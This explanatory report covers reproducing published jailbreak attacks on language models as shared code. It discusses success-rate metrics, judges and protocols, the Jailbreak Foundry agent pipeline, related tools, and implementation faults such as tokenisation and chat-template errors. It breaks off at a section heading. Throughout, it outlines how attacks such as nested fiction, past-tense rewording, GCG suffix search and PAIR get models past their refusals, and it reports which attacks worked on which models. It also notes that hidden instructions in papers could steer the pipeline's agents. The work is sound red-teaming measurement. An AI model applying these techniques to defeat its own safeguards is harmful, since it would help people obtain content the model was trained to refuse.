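# Reproducing published jailbreak attacks as reusable code: how faithful the copies are and why success rates differ

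## What an attack success rate measures and what it means to reproduce one

A jailbreak attack is a way of writing inputs so that a language model answers a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some attacks wrap the request in fixed framing, such as a fictional scene. Others are programs that search for an input that works, either by trying many wordings or by appending a string of odd characters and adjusting it until the model stops refusing. Researchers publish these attacks in papers, usually with a success rate given as a percentage, and other researchers rebuild them to test newer models and defences. The rebuilt attack often has a different success rate from the original, and it is not obvious whether the copy is wrong, the original figure was fragile, or the two experiments measured different things.

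The target model is the model under attack (many papers say "victim model"). The judge decides whether a response counts as a success; it may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a second language model with written instructions. A harness is a shared test system that supplies the requests, calls the target model, applies the judge and records the results. A module is an attack written as code to a fixed interface so that a harness can run it. An attack's reference repository is the code released by its own authors.

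Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the attacker's task in one line. Given a harmful goal *G*, find an input *P* such that

$$\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\,G)=\mathrm{True},$$

where LLM(*P*) is the target model's response to *P*. The judge is part of the definition here. Two teams with different judges are, strictly speaking, looking for different things, even if they run identical code.

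### From responses to a rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which the attack succeeds. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it as their main metric. They counted a request as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at carrying it out, and noted that deciding this may take human judgment.

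That definition is clear enough when the target model gives one response per request. Many attacks collect several. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the common rule for that case. Take *n* requests and allow at most *K* responses to each. Let *y<sub>it</sub>* be the target model's response to request *q<sub>i</sub>* on attempt *t*, and let *J* equal 1 if the judge accepts that response as a success and 0 if not. Then

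$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, t\le K_i:\; J(q_i,y_{it})=1\big],\qquad K_i\le K.$$

The bracket equals 1 if at least one response to request *i* satisfies the judge, and 0 otherwise. *K<sub>i</sub>* is the number of attempts made on request *i*, which may be smaller than *K* because many attacks stop at the first success.

Suppose an attack runs on five requests with three responses to each, and the judge returns these labels:

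| Request | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the five requests have at least one success, so the ASR is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the fifteen responses are successes, which is about 27%. If the experimenter had allowed one response per request, only B would have counted as a success and the ASR would be 20%. An attack that stops at the first success for each request makes twelve calls to the target model instead of fifteen, but its ASR is still 60%. If a stricter judge rejected A's third response and agreed on everything else, the ASR would drop to 40%.

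An attack success rate of 60% here means that the attack succeeded at least once within three tries on 60% of the requests, not that 60% of its attempts worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) consider the term "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, when the quantity is a fraction of goals met.

### What the figure depends on besides the attack

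In a conference presentation of *Jailbreak Foundry*, their system for rebuilding attacks, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write attack success rate as a function: ASR = f(dataset, model, judge, protocol). Their example compares two published rates, 82.2% for QueryAttack, which recasts a request as a structured query, and 88.0% for Past-Tense, which rewrites a request in the past tense. The higher rate doesn't show that Past-Tense is the stronger attack, because the two were tested under different conditions. QueryAttack was tested on the AdvBench dataset with GPT-4 as the target model, and Past-Tense on JailbreakBench with GPT-4o. Both experiments used a GPT-4 judge, but each paper followed its own protocol.

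**Dataset.** Most published attack success rates come from one of two collections. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with their attack, holds 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions and 500 harmful strings for a separate test in which the model must produce an exact text. Many papers use only 50 of the instructions, and Nguyen and colleagues explain that this subset removes duplicates and near-duplicates. JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55% of these behaviours and took the rest from AdvBench and two related earlier collections. With 50 requests, each one accounts for 2 percentage points, so a 2-point difference between two experiments may reflect a single response.

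The same attack can succeed on most requests to one model and almost none to another. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) on open models, then tried them on commercial models with 388 AdvBench requests. For their strongest variant, they counted a success if any of several suffixes worked. Its success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. All three models are long out of date, but the spread shows why an ASR means little unless the target model is named.

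The choice of judge, the method used to decide whether a response counts as a success, can change an attack success rate by tens of percentage points. A judge that only checks for stock refusal phrases counts any response without one as a success, even if the response never addresses the request. A language model judge may instead use a grading rubric that requires the answer to be specific and usable.

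**Protocol.** The protocol covers everything else about the run: the attempt budget (how many tries the attack gets per request before it counts as failed), the stopping rule, the system prompt, the limit on response length, and the sampling temperature, which sets how random each response is. A larger budget raises the rate without making any single attempt more effective. The protocol can differ even within one table. Zou and colleagues removed the randomness from the GPT and Claude models' responses, but for Google's PaLM-2 they kept the default random sampling, checked eight responses and counted a success if any of them complied. The attack therefore had more chances to succeed on PaLM-2, where they report a rate of 66.0%, than on the other models in the same row.

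There is no single success rate that a copy of PAIR should reach, because experiments with PAIR differ in several of these ingredients at once. In this attack, a second language model proposes a wording, reads the target model's response and tries again. The 2024 revision of *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports 48% on GPT-4, using JailbreakBench requests, a classifier called Llama Guard as the judge, and up to 90 queries per request. Fang and colleagues list a published rate of 62.0% for PAIR on GPT-4, using AdvBench and a GPT-4 judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR on smaller open models and allowed at most nine target responses instead of 90.

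### The same steps or the same number

"We reproduced the attack" can mean that the new code performs the same steps as the original method or that it gives the same attack success rate (ASR). The first is implementation fidelity, which requires the same wording, order of operations, and rules for choosing among candidates and for abandoning an attempt. Checking it means reading the two programs side by side or comparing what they produce at each step. People tend to treat a matching success rate as proof of implementation fidelity, presumably because rates are much easier to compare than programs. Fang and colleagues state that "ASR alone does not establish implementation fidelity", and their results include most of the cases needed to show why.

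| | Rate close to the reported one | Rate far from the reported one |
|---|---|---|
| **Same steps** | DeepInception: 41.6% reported, 42.0% reproduced | ReNeLLM: 58.9% reported, 72.4% reproduced |
| **Different steps** | Constructed case: a copy lacks the original's retry loop, but the target model complies at the first try, so both score 100% | GTA rebuilt from the paper's text alone: 48.6 points below the version built with the authors' code |

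DeepInception places the request inside a nested fictional scene. The team compared the rebuilt module with the reference repository by hand on eight criteria and found that the prompts and defaults differed only in two grammar corrections. The attack success rate also matched. This is what most people mean by a successful reproduction.

ReNeLLM rewrites a request several times and embeds the result in a scenario. The same kind of check found near-identical prompts and the same rewriting loop, search budget and stopping rule, yet the copy scored 13.5 points higher than the paper reported. The copy does differ from the original in small ways. Some of its bookkeeping variables are different, it contains fallback code that never runs, and it fixes the sampling temperature, where the original draws a new value for each call. It is unclear whether the fixed temperature explains any of the 13.5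 points. Because of these differences, a reader could argue for placing ReNeLLM one row below "same steps". The copy of ISA, an attack that disguises the intent behind a request, scored lower than the original, at 56.0% against a reported 72.0%, although the team's review found that the core logic already matched the original code. The team suspects that the gap comes from message formatting, response-length defaults and other details outside the core logic.

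GTA, a multi-turn attack built on game-theory scenarios, reached its reported 100% success rate when the system could consult the authors' code. Without the code, the rate fell by 48.6 percentage points. The experiment varied only access to the repository, so the paper's text probably left choices open and the system made some of them differently. This inference rests on the drop in the rate, which is weaker evidence than a line-by-line comparison would be.

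In the bottom-left cell, a matching rate hides the copy's fault. This can happen through saturation, when the target model complies with nearly everything and a damaged copy and a perfect copy both score near 100%. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for tests in a single setting. It can also happen when two errors cancel, for example when a copy makes too few attempts but a lenient judge counts more of them as successes. A match at 42% on a resistant target is therefore better evidence about the code than a match at 100%, though it is still indirect.

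### The reproduction gap and two kinds of test

The reproduction gap is the reproduced ASR minus the reported ASR, in percentage points. ReNeLLM's gap is +13.5 and ISA's is −16.0. Positive and negative gaps cancel when averaged, so the mean of these two is −1.25, which looks like near-perfect agreement. The mean of their absolute values is 14.75.

Calculating the gap also requires choosing which reported rate to subtract. Suppose an engineer rebuilds PAIR and measures 55% on GPT-4. That is 7 points above the reported 48% and 7 points below the reported 62.0%. Either comparison is meaningful only if the engineer used the same dataset, judge and protocol that produced the reported figure. When a paper reports several configurations, Fang and colleagues use the one in its main results table with the most recent GPT-family model.

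A matched-setting evaluation tests the rebuilt attack with the original paper's dataset, target model, judge and protocol, as far as these are available. Some papers used human judges, whom the Jailbreak Foundry team replaced with GPT-4o, and some omit the sampling or retry settings. The team therefore describes the gaps between reported and reproduced success rates as estimates under matched settings, not exact values.

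A standardised evaluation tests many attacks with the same dataset, judge and protocol, whatever their original papers used. Fang and colleagues also ran one, using AdvBench requests, a GPT-4o judge and ten target models. They kept the parameters from each attack's own paper, so the number of attempts allowed still differs between attacks, and the protocol is less fully standardised than the dataset and judge.

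A matched-setting evaluation tests whether a copy behaves as the paper reported. A standardised evaluation compares attacks and models with one another, on the assumption that the copies are sound. Under matched settings, the DeepInception module scored 0.4 points above the reported 41.6%. In the standardised run it scored 0%, but the target was GPT-5.1, a much later model than GPT-4, the original target. Treating that 41.6-point drop as a reproduction gap would wrongly suggest that the copy is badly broken.

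### From single repositories to agent-written modules

In 2023, researchers usually shared an attack in a repository for a single paper, as Zou and colleagues did with their suffix search. Each repository tends to have its own way of calling models, its own judge and its own logs. Some teams released less than that, and Chao and colleagues complained in the JailbreakBench paper of withheld prompts, closed code and commercial models that change over time. They fixed the dataset, judge and evaluation procedure and archived the attack inputs, but deliberately left attack implementations unstandardised. Other groups did standardise the attacks in 2024. HarmBench implemented a range of them, and the EasyJailbreak framework covered eleven. Engineers still had to write and check each module by hand, which is slow work when there are now more than 200 attacks, according to a catalogue that Fang and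 colleagues cite. In 2025 several groups built agents (language models that plan, write and run code over many steps) to turn machine-learning papers into working programs, and in 2026 Jailbreak Foundry applied the approach to jailbreak papers. Engineers also kept building frameworks by hand, including TeleAI-Safety (2025) and OpenRT (2026).

As copies become easier to make, it becomes more important to decide what a good copy should achieve, and there are three views on this. The first is that researchers can rebuild published attacks closely enough to match their reported success rates, and that a match under the original settings is good reason to trust the copy in further tests. The second is that a shared implementation should put correctness before faithfulness, so its maintainers should fix errors in the original code even when the fix moves the rate away from the published figure.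 The third, which Chouldechova and colleagues argue at length, is that a success rate is not a property of the attack alone, and that two rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly.

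## The case that published attacks can be rebuilt to match their reported rates

Researchers who test a new model want to know how well it resists current attacks, but a benchmark's list of attacks is current only on the day it is released. In their conference talk, Fang and colleagues call the resulting shortfall a coverage gap, and they cite a dataset of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024. In their paper on Jailbreak Foundry, they write that attacks reach benchmarks weeks or months late because engineers add them by hand, and that the quality of each copy depends on the engineer. They didn't time any engineers, so how much time automation saves is unknown, though it almost certainly saves some.

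Running the original code, where it exists, would be simpler than rebuilding the attack. But each repository has its own harness and judge, so success rates from different repositories may differ for reasons unrelated to the attacks. The Jailbreak Foundry team also found no usable code for eight of its 30 attacks.

One answer to both problems is that researchers can and should match published rates. They would rebuild each attack inside one harness, run it first under the conditions of its own paper, and use it in other tests once its success rate agrees with the published one. Fang and colleagues call this first run a "credibility bridge". DeepInception's 0% on GPT-5.1 could mean that the model resists the attack or that the copy is broken. The close match to the published rate on GPT-4 makes a broken copy much less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a module might format its messages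 in a way that works with GPT-4 but not with a later model.

### One interface for every attack

Jailbreak Foundry consists of a shared library, a pipeline of language-model agents that writes the attack modules, and a harness that runs them. The library requires every module to supply one function, which takes a harmful request and returns the input for the target model, and a list of the attack's parameters with their types and default values. The library also handles tasks common to most attacks: connecting to model providers, retrying failed calls, storing earlier results, counting tokens and writing logs. Because all modules share the same interface, the harness can load any of them by name, change its parameters from a configuration file and run it with any available dataset, target model and judge.

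The library's convention for handling errors directly affects the success rate. Many attacks call a helper model, for example to rewrite the request, and these calls sometimes fail. When one does, the module must not substitute a default value. The error ends the attempt, and the harness leaves that request out of the ASR. The team chose this so that broken runs would not inflate the rate, but it also shrinks the denominator. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 50 requests and five others end in errors, the harness reports 30/45, or 66.7%. Counting the errors as failures would give 60%.

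### From a paper to a module

The pipeline converts the paper to plain text and downloads its repository if the paper links to one. A planner, for which the team used Gemini 3 Pro, reads both, including the paper's appendices, where many authors give the exact wording of an attack they describe only loosely in the main text. The planner then writes a specification rather than code. The specification lists the attack's steps in order, template wording, parameters and defaults, and stopping conditions, and shows where each fits in the library's interface. It also records where the paper and the repository disagree.

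The coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) writes the module from the specification and consults the repository if there is one. It then runs a short test and repairs the module until the test finishes without an error on at least one request. This catches crashes and missing imports, but a module that runs without errors can still carry out the wrong attack.

The auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) looks for that kind of mistake by reading the module without running it and citing the lines that implement each item in the specification. Fang and colleagues chose reading over running because a small change in a template or a loop can alter an attack considerably and still go unnoticed in a few trial runs. The auditor accepts a module only if it matches the specification completely, so it rejects any module with a missing step, a wrong default value, a different order of operations or an undocumented addition that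 changes behaviour. It is allowed to accept code that reaches the same result in a different way or runs faster without changing behaviour.

After a rejection, the coder revises the module using a list of faults. In the next round, the auditor checks whether the coder has fixed them, rechecks some of the parts it had already passed, and looks for new faults. The team capped the number of rounds because it saw little improvement after the first few. If the module still falls short at the cap, the pipeline keeps the best version, so the benchmark may include modules that never met the auditor's standard of complete agreement. Eleven of the 30 attacks went through five rounds, and none went through more. If five was the cap, some of those eleven may have been kept without the auditor's acceptance, although Fang and colleagues describe the counts as the rounds needed to reach acceptance.

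### Which source decides, and what counts as the attack

Papers, repositories and frameworks often conflict, and an auditor without a rule for settling them could send the same module back indefinitely. Jailbreak Foundry puts the specification first, then the library's interface, then the paper's repository, which the auditor consults only where the specification leaves something open. For example, if a paper describes generating ten candidate wordings but its code generates five, the module should generate ten, because the specification follows the paper. If the paper gave no number, the planner would take five from the code. If neither source gave one, the auditor would note the ambiguity and check only that the coder's choice doesn't contradict anything else. The auditor may not invent requirements that appear in neither the specification nor the interface.

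This ranking makes disputes easy to settle, but it means the auditor compares the module with the specification rather than with the paper. If the planner misreads the paper, the coder will implement the misreading and the auditor will pass it. The matched-setting run is the first step that can expose such an error. In the team's experiments with substitute models, a weaker model affected results most when it served as the planner.

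Retries, restarts and similar search controls needed a rule of their own. In many repositories a single script writes the attack input, sends it to the target model, judges the response and tries again. Jailbreak Foundry separates the attack from the evaluation, and a coder who splits such a script could easily take the retry loop for part of the evaluation and leave it out. The copy would then make one attempt where the original made many. Past-Tense, for instance, allows 20 rewrites of a request by default. If each rewrite had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 rewrites would succeed on

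$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 64\%$$

of requests, and a copy without the loop would succeed on 5%. (The 5% is made up, and real attempts on the same request are not independent.) The system therefore treats any loop that materially affects success as part of the attack. The module has to contain the loop and expose its limit as a parameter, and the auditor must reject a module that doesn't.

The same reasoning applies to scores that an attack uses while it searches. PAIR rates each response from the target model to decide what to try next. That rating is part of the method, so the module has its own code for it instead of using the harness's judge. Otherwise, switching judges for a standardised evaluation would also change the attack.

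### The matched-setting run and the headline result

Once the audit loop ends, the harness runs the matched-setting evaluation and computes the reproduction gap. If the module's success rate is more than 10 points below the reported rate, a different coding agent tries one more time to repair the module.

The team used only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. The resulting 30 attacks include several pairs of variants from the same paper, and the team counts them as 26 separate implementations. Of the 30, sixteen build a single input with no search, five try many random variants, three choose among candidates from a stored history, and six adjust their input after reading the target model's responses.

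The main evidence for matching is the mean gap of +0.26 percentage points that Fang and colleagues report across the 30 attacks. These attacks have very different mechanisms, target models and judges, and eight were rebuilt from the paper's text alone. In a summary for general readers, Fang and colleagues more cautiously say the system was "usually matching" the reported rates. The caution is warranted because positive and negative gaps cancel out in a mean.

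### Time, tokens and lines of code

Writing a module took 28.2 minutes on average, with a median of 25.0 minutes and a range from 3 to 96. The planner took about four minutes, and each audit took a little over three. Coding took about 20 minutes, most of which was spent running tests. The 28.2 minutes do not include the matched-setting run, which could easily take longer than the coding for some attacks. For example, 50 requests with 20 attempts each, at five seconds an attempt, would take up to 83 minutes if the harness ran them one after another.

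The team also counted tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, for 12 of the attacks. The average was 3.86 million per attack. Of these, 3.24 million were cached, meaning the provider had already processed the same text and usually charges less for it. Attacks that build a single input used the most tokens, at 4.41 million, although their algorithms are the simplest. Fang and colleagues attribute this to extracting long templates or adapting untidy repositories. The ranking could easily change, since the sample had only three attacks of each type.

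Shared code makes the modules short. The 22 attacks with usable repositories come from 19 codebases totaling 22,714 lines. The corresponding modules total 9,549 lines, a reduction of 58%. Counting the shared library's 2,014-line core once brings the total to 11,563 lines and the reduction to 49%. The library's share of the total shrinks with each new attack.

Fang and colleagues also report that shared code makes up 82.5% of an average module. For a module with *L* lines of its own, this share is

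$$\frac{2014}{2014+L}.$$

DeepInception has 101 lines, so its share is 2014/2115, or 95%. GTA has 1,385 lines and a share of 59%. Averaging over the 26 implementations gives the reported 82.5%. The formula counts the entire library core towards every module, whether or not the module uses all of it. The average therefore reflects how small the modules are next to the library, rather than how much of the code an attack runs is shared.

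None of this is evidence of fidelity. A module can be short because the library has replaced the original's logging and evaluation scripts, or because the coder left out a retry loop, and the line count looks the same either way. To separate the two, the team counted the lines that carry out the attack itself in three cases:

| Attack | Whole original repository | Whole module | Attack logic in the repository | Attack logic in the module |
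|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 536 | 101 | 18 | 18 |
| ReNeLLM | 2,081 | 390 | 218 | 202 |
| QueryAttack | about 1,540 | 1,049 | 938 | 810 |

For DeepInception and ReNeLLM, nearly all the reduction in code comes from outside the attack itself. QueryAttack's core lost 128 lines, and checking whether any of them were important requires reading both versions. A few modules are longer than their originals. TrojFill's grew by 84% because the original repository consisted mostly of code for particular models' requests and responses, while the module had to contain the whole method. Fang and colleagues acknowledge the measure's limits and treat the compression ratio as a matter of engineering and maintenance only.

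### What thirty attacks on ten models add

The standardised evaluation of all 30 attacks on ten target models produced 300 success rates, whereas the original papers give only scattered figures from incompatible experiments. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B. None of these is among the newest models any longer, so the rates themselves are mostly of historical interest, and the pattern in them matters more for the argument.

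GPT-5.1 had an average ASR of 29.5%, but hardly any single attack scored close to that. Six attacks scored 0%, including DeepInception, AIM and TAP, a branching version of PAIR. The two variants of JAIL-CON, which makes the model handle two tasks at once, scored 94% and 90%. A benchmark frozen in early 2024 might well have included TAP and DeepInception, which date from 2023, but could not have included JAIL-CON, which appeared in October 2025. It would have made GPT-5.1 look far more robust than it was. An attack's age doesn't fully explain its score, though, because AIM also dates from 2025.

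GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, looked even more resistant. The attacks' ASR against it averaged 9.13%, and half of them never succeeded. But Mousetrap, which hides the request behind a series of transformations that the model has to undo, reached 82%, and RTS-Attack, which places the request in a report for analysis, reached 51.1%. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average was 78.8%, and all 30 attacks succeeded on at least half of the requests. Twenty of the 30 attacks had an ASR of 50% or more on at least six of the ten targets.

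The grid also lets researchers compare kinds of attack, which they could not do using separate papers. Attacks that wrap the request in code, a query or another formal structure had the highest average success rate across all targets, at 66.0%, and simple rewording had the lowest, at 39.3%. The ranking depends heavily on the target. Attacks using formal structures averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that commercial assistants are more exposed because their developers train them to handle structured requests well. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

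Some of the comparisons rest on very few attacks. Fang and colleagues report that attacks that try many random variants did worse on GPT-4 than attacks that learn from the model's responses (45.0% against 71.5%) and better on GPT-5.1 (50.9% against 26.8%). They conclude that the best search strategy depends on the target model. But the random-variant group has only five attacks, and two of them are the JAIL-CON variants. If the group figure is a simple mean, the other three averaged 23.5% on GPT-5.1, slightly below the 26.8% for attacks that learn from responses. The reversal may therefore reflect JAIL-CON's unusual format more than the search strategy.

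The attacks also differ in how many tokens they use. The team kept a different attempt limit for each attack because a common limit might have made some attacks work in ways their authors never intended. To put the rates in context, the team plotted ASR against the average number of tokens per request. PAIR and GTA had high rates but used far more tokens than ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR, whose rates were competitive. Someone testing with a limited number of tokens could reasonably choose different attacks from someone seeking the highest rate.

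### Systems before and after

Agents wrote attack code from papers before Jailbreak Foundry existed. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, March 2025) describes a system that finds new attacks in the literature and adds them to its collection. One agent searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year and scores each on novelty, difference from attacks already in the collection and reported performance. This agent also combines ideas from several papers into new attacks. Another agent writes each chosen attack as code with a common interface. A third part picks attacks, often several together, for each harmful request.

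Before adding an attack to its collection, AutoRedTeamer tests the new code on some of the requests from the HarmBench benchmark. If fewer than 30% succeed, the agent fixes errors or improves the design. Unlike a matched-setting run, this check does not test whether the code reproduces the published success rate. An attack with a published rate of 88% could succeed less than half as often after being rebuilt and still pass. A perfect copy of an attack that works poorly on the chosen target would fail, and the agent might then turn it into a different attack from the one published.

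Zhou and colleagues didn't compare their versions with published rates in any of their experiments, so AutoRedTeamer can't support the claim that rebuilt attacks match their originals. For example, their version of Past-Tense had an ASR of 31% on Llama 3.1 70B. Fang and colleagues cite a rate of 88.0% from the original Past-Tense paper, but that was for GPT-4o, with other requests and up to 20 rewrites. The 57-point difference could come from the model, the requests, the number of attempts or a fault in the code, and the experiment didn't isolate any of these. Zhou and colleagues wanted to build a tester that finds as many weaknesses as possible rather than to copy published attacks. The new attacks helped with that, since the full collection had an ASR of 82% on Llama 3.1 70B, against 75% with only the human-written attacks it started from.

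Better support comes from *PIXJAIL* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a successor that applies the division into planner, coder and auditor to attacks that try to make text-to-image models produce forbidden pictures. For eleven rebuilt attacks, seven from official code and four from scratch, the paper reports an average error of 2.1% and a median of 0% under the original papers' settings. Success with images also depends on safety filters and the image generator's settings, so the system builds the evaluation as separate software and audits that too. It repairs a module whose success rate is too far above or below the published one, whereas Jailbreak Foundry repairs a module only when its rate is too low.

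This gives the view some support, with two reservations. First, Sheng and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion and related open models. Anyone can download the same version that the original authors attacked, which is often impossible with a commercial language model, so close agreement was probably easier to reach. Second, the two projects are not fully independent, because one of *PIXJAIL*'s two lead authors and the first author of Jailbreak Foundry are both at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

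### Limits of scope and the dual-use question

Jailbreak Foundry covers only text attacks that work without full access to the target model. Attacks that use a model's internal gradients would need an interface that the library doesn't yet have. This excludes the suffix search of Zou and colleagues, one of the best-known jailbreak attacks. When a new attack doesn't fit the interface, an engineer has to extend the library because the pipeline can't. The library can include defences, but the published experiments don't use any. The match between reported and reproduced rates has therefore been shown only for one large class of attacks, and it may not hold for the rest.

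The pipeline is itself open to attack because its agents read strangers' papers and repositories, which could contain hidden instructions that steer the planner, the coder or the auditor. Fang and colleagues recommend that future versions treat all this material as untrusted and inspect repositories in isolation.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that a system that turns papers into working attacks reduces engineering work for attackers as well as researchers, so attackers could run known attacks more easily and on a larger scale. They call for responsible deployment and release but don't specify what that would require. In their talk, they describe the intended users as researchers and authorised testers, and they distinguish standardised measurement from publishing "operational attack recipes".

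That distinction is hard to maintain for software that produces runnable attacks, especially as the team has made its code public and runs a leaderboard that accepts new attacks. Working code for 22 of the 30 attacks was already online, so a tidier version probably helps a determined attacker only a little. For the eight that the team rebuilt from text alone, a released module may be the first working version that most people could obtain. The project's benefit and risk are both greatest for these eight attacks.

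Other teams faced the same choice and also published. Chao and colleagues judged in 2024 that releasing JailbreakBench, with its archive of successful attack inputs, would be "a net positive for the community". Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that AutoRedTeamer could help attackers, and reported the weaknesses they found to the model providers before publication. The impact statement for Jailbreak Foundry does not mention notifying providers. The team rebuilt attacks that were already public, but the success rates on GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B were new, and providers could have used early notice of those.

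## The case for correcting shared implementations instead of matching published figures

Matching a published success rate is reassuring only if the original code was sound. If that code had a fault that weakened the attack, a perfect copy would reproduce both the fault and the rate, while a copy without the fault would miss the published figure and look broken. Maintainers of shared attack code therefore have to decide what to do about errors in the originals.

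In *AdversariaLLM*, Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) favor correcting shared implementations. They complain of a "fragmented and oftentimes buggy ecosystem" of attack code, and offer a toolbox with twelve attacks, several datasets and access to open models. They compare results for the same attack on the same model and requests before and after a fix, rather than comparing their versions with the rates in the attacks' own papers. Most of the faults they describe are in the software between the attack and the target model, which turns text into the model's input and collects the response.

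### Inputs that nobody could type

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens by fixed rules before a language model processes it. Some attacks skip the text and manipulate tokens directly. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the suffix search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023.

No text produces certain sequences of tokens. Suppose a sentence ends in "test" and the program appends a token for "ing", so that the input ends in two tokens, "test" and "ing". A person who wants to send the same input has to type "testing", which the tokenizer may well turn into a single token. The model then reads a different input from the one the program tried. If an attack is recorded as succeeding with such a sequence, nobody could repeat that success through a chat window or a provider's interface, because both accept only text.

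Existing GCG code converts the suffix to text and back, and rejects any suffix whose tokens change. But it checks the suffix alone, and a token such as "ing" can pass that check yet merge with the text next to it. *AdversariaLLM* runs the same check on the whole conversation, including the markers around the user's message, so it also catches these merges.

The team compared the two checks on 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate inputs. The older check rejected 54.7% of sequences and the new one 56.4%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points that the paper reports as "2% more". If both percentages refer to the 750,000 candidates, the older check let through about 12,750 unusable ones, or roughly four per run, which is how such a small share could affect 94% of the runs. In the worst cases, the new check removed up to 15% more candidates.

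An affected run doesn't necessarily end in a false success, because the search may still settle on a usable candidate. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with the same first author, reports results for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with each kind of check. The ASR was 78% with the older check and 77% with the stricter one, so this widespread fault hardly changed the result on that model.

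### Chat templates and an invisible token

A chat template is the set of markers and fixed text that software places around each message to show the model who is speaking and where a turn ends. A model trained on one template may respond differently under another. Beyer and colleagues found that some models in Hugging Face's widely used software library came with templates that differed from the developer's own, while others had the wrong end-of-turn tokens or input length limit. These problems don't necessarily cause an error message, so an engineer can run a whole experiment without noticing them.

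Omitting a white-space token can also change the success rate considerably. Llama 2 almost always starts its responses with this token, which disappears when software converts the response back to text. GCG searches for a suffix that makes a chosen opening of the response more likely. If that opening lacks the token, much of the search goes toward making the model skip it. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran both versions on 100 requests from HarmBench. After 250 search steps, the ASR was 91% with the token and 63% without it. Both figures count a request as a success if any input tried during the search worked.

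*AdversariaLLM* reports that corrections to tokenisation raise the ASR by "up to 28%" on some models but doesn't specify whether that is relative or in percentage points. It is almost certainly in points, because the increase from 63% to 91% above is 28 points, or 44% in relative terms. This is an inference, since *AdversariaLLM* used a larger set of HarmBench requests, but the attack and the model are the same. The paper plots the gain for Llama 2 7B only, and most of it probably comes from the white-space token, since a stricter check on candidates can hardly make an attack more successful.

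Researchers often use GCG as the baseline for new attacks, so a fault that lowers its score from 91% to 63% would make a new attack look much better than it is. It would also make Llama 2 look safer than it is.

Corrections can lower the rate too. On Llama 3.1 8B, the position paper reports these results for GCG with 100 requests:

| Configuration | ASR |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template, strict check, weights stored in 16 bits | 77% |
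| As above, but with Hugging Face's default template | 85% |
| As above, but with the older check | 78% |
| As above, but with a check that permits unusual characters | 73% |
| As above, but with weights stored in 8 bits | 71% |
| As above, but without a system message | 47% |

Each later row changes one thing in the first row. The team regards all six configurations as honest attempts that a researcher might make. The template recommended by Llama's own developer gave a rate 8 points lower than the library's default. The team attributes this drop to the template and the stricter check together, but according to the paper's table both configurations used the strict check, so only the template differed. Removing the system message lowered the rate by 30 points, but the right setting differs between models. For Llama 2, the same team left the system message out, on Meta's recommendation.

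The position paper also criticizes researchers for rarely reporting statistical uncertainty, and the criticism applies to some of its own comparisons. With 100 requests per configuration and runs treated as independent, an 8-point difference is about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Both configurations used the same requests, so a paired test might be more decisive. The 28-point effect on Llama 2 is about five standard errors and is not in serious doubt.

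### Responses that change in a batch

To save time, software often sends a model several inputs at once in a batch, padding the shorter ones with filler tokens to make them all the same length. If the model always picks the most probable next token, an input should get the same response in a batch as it gets alone. Tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens it picks, and the rest of the response may then diverge. But Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues found much larger deviations than rounding would explain when they used Hugging Face's standard function, and they wrote a replacement.

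With the replacement, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same 256-token response as an unbatched run 71% of the time, compared with 19% with the standard function. The paper reports that, across six models, the replacement made the stretch of identical tokens at the start of a response 2.12 times as long on average.

Most of the models clearly improved, but it is unclear by how much. If 71% of Llama 3.1's responses matched for all 256 tokens, its average match would be at least 182 tokens, but the paper's appendix gives 52.85. The averages over all six models rose from 22.10 to 55.60 tokens, a factor of 2.5 rather than 2.12. The appendix may count only responses that diverged at some point, or many responses may have ended early, but the paper doesn't explain. Phi-3 Mini got worse, with its average match falling from 54.50 to 45.55 tokens.

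The team also did not measure how batching affects the success rate, and a judge can give the same verdict on two responses that differ in wording. The result for the R2D2 model is the most worrying, because its developers trained it specifically to resist attacks. With the standard function, its batched responses matched the unbatched ones for 0.45 tokens on average, so many must have differed from the first token. Someone who tested that defence in batches may have measured something other than the model's normal behaviour.

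### What makes a correction correct

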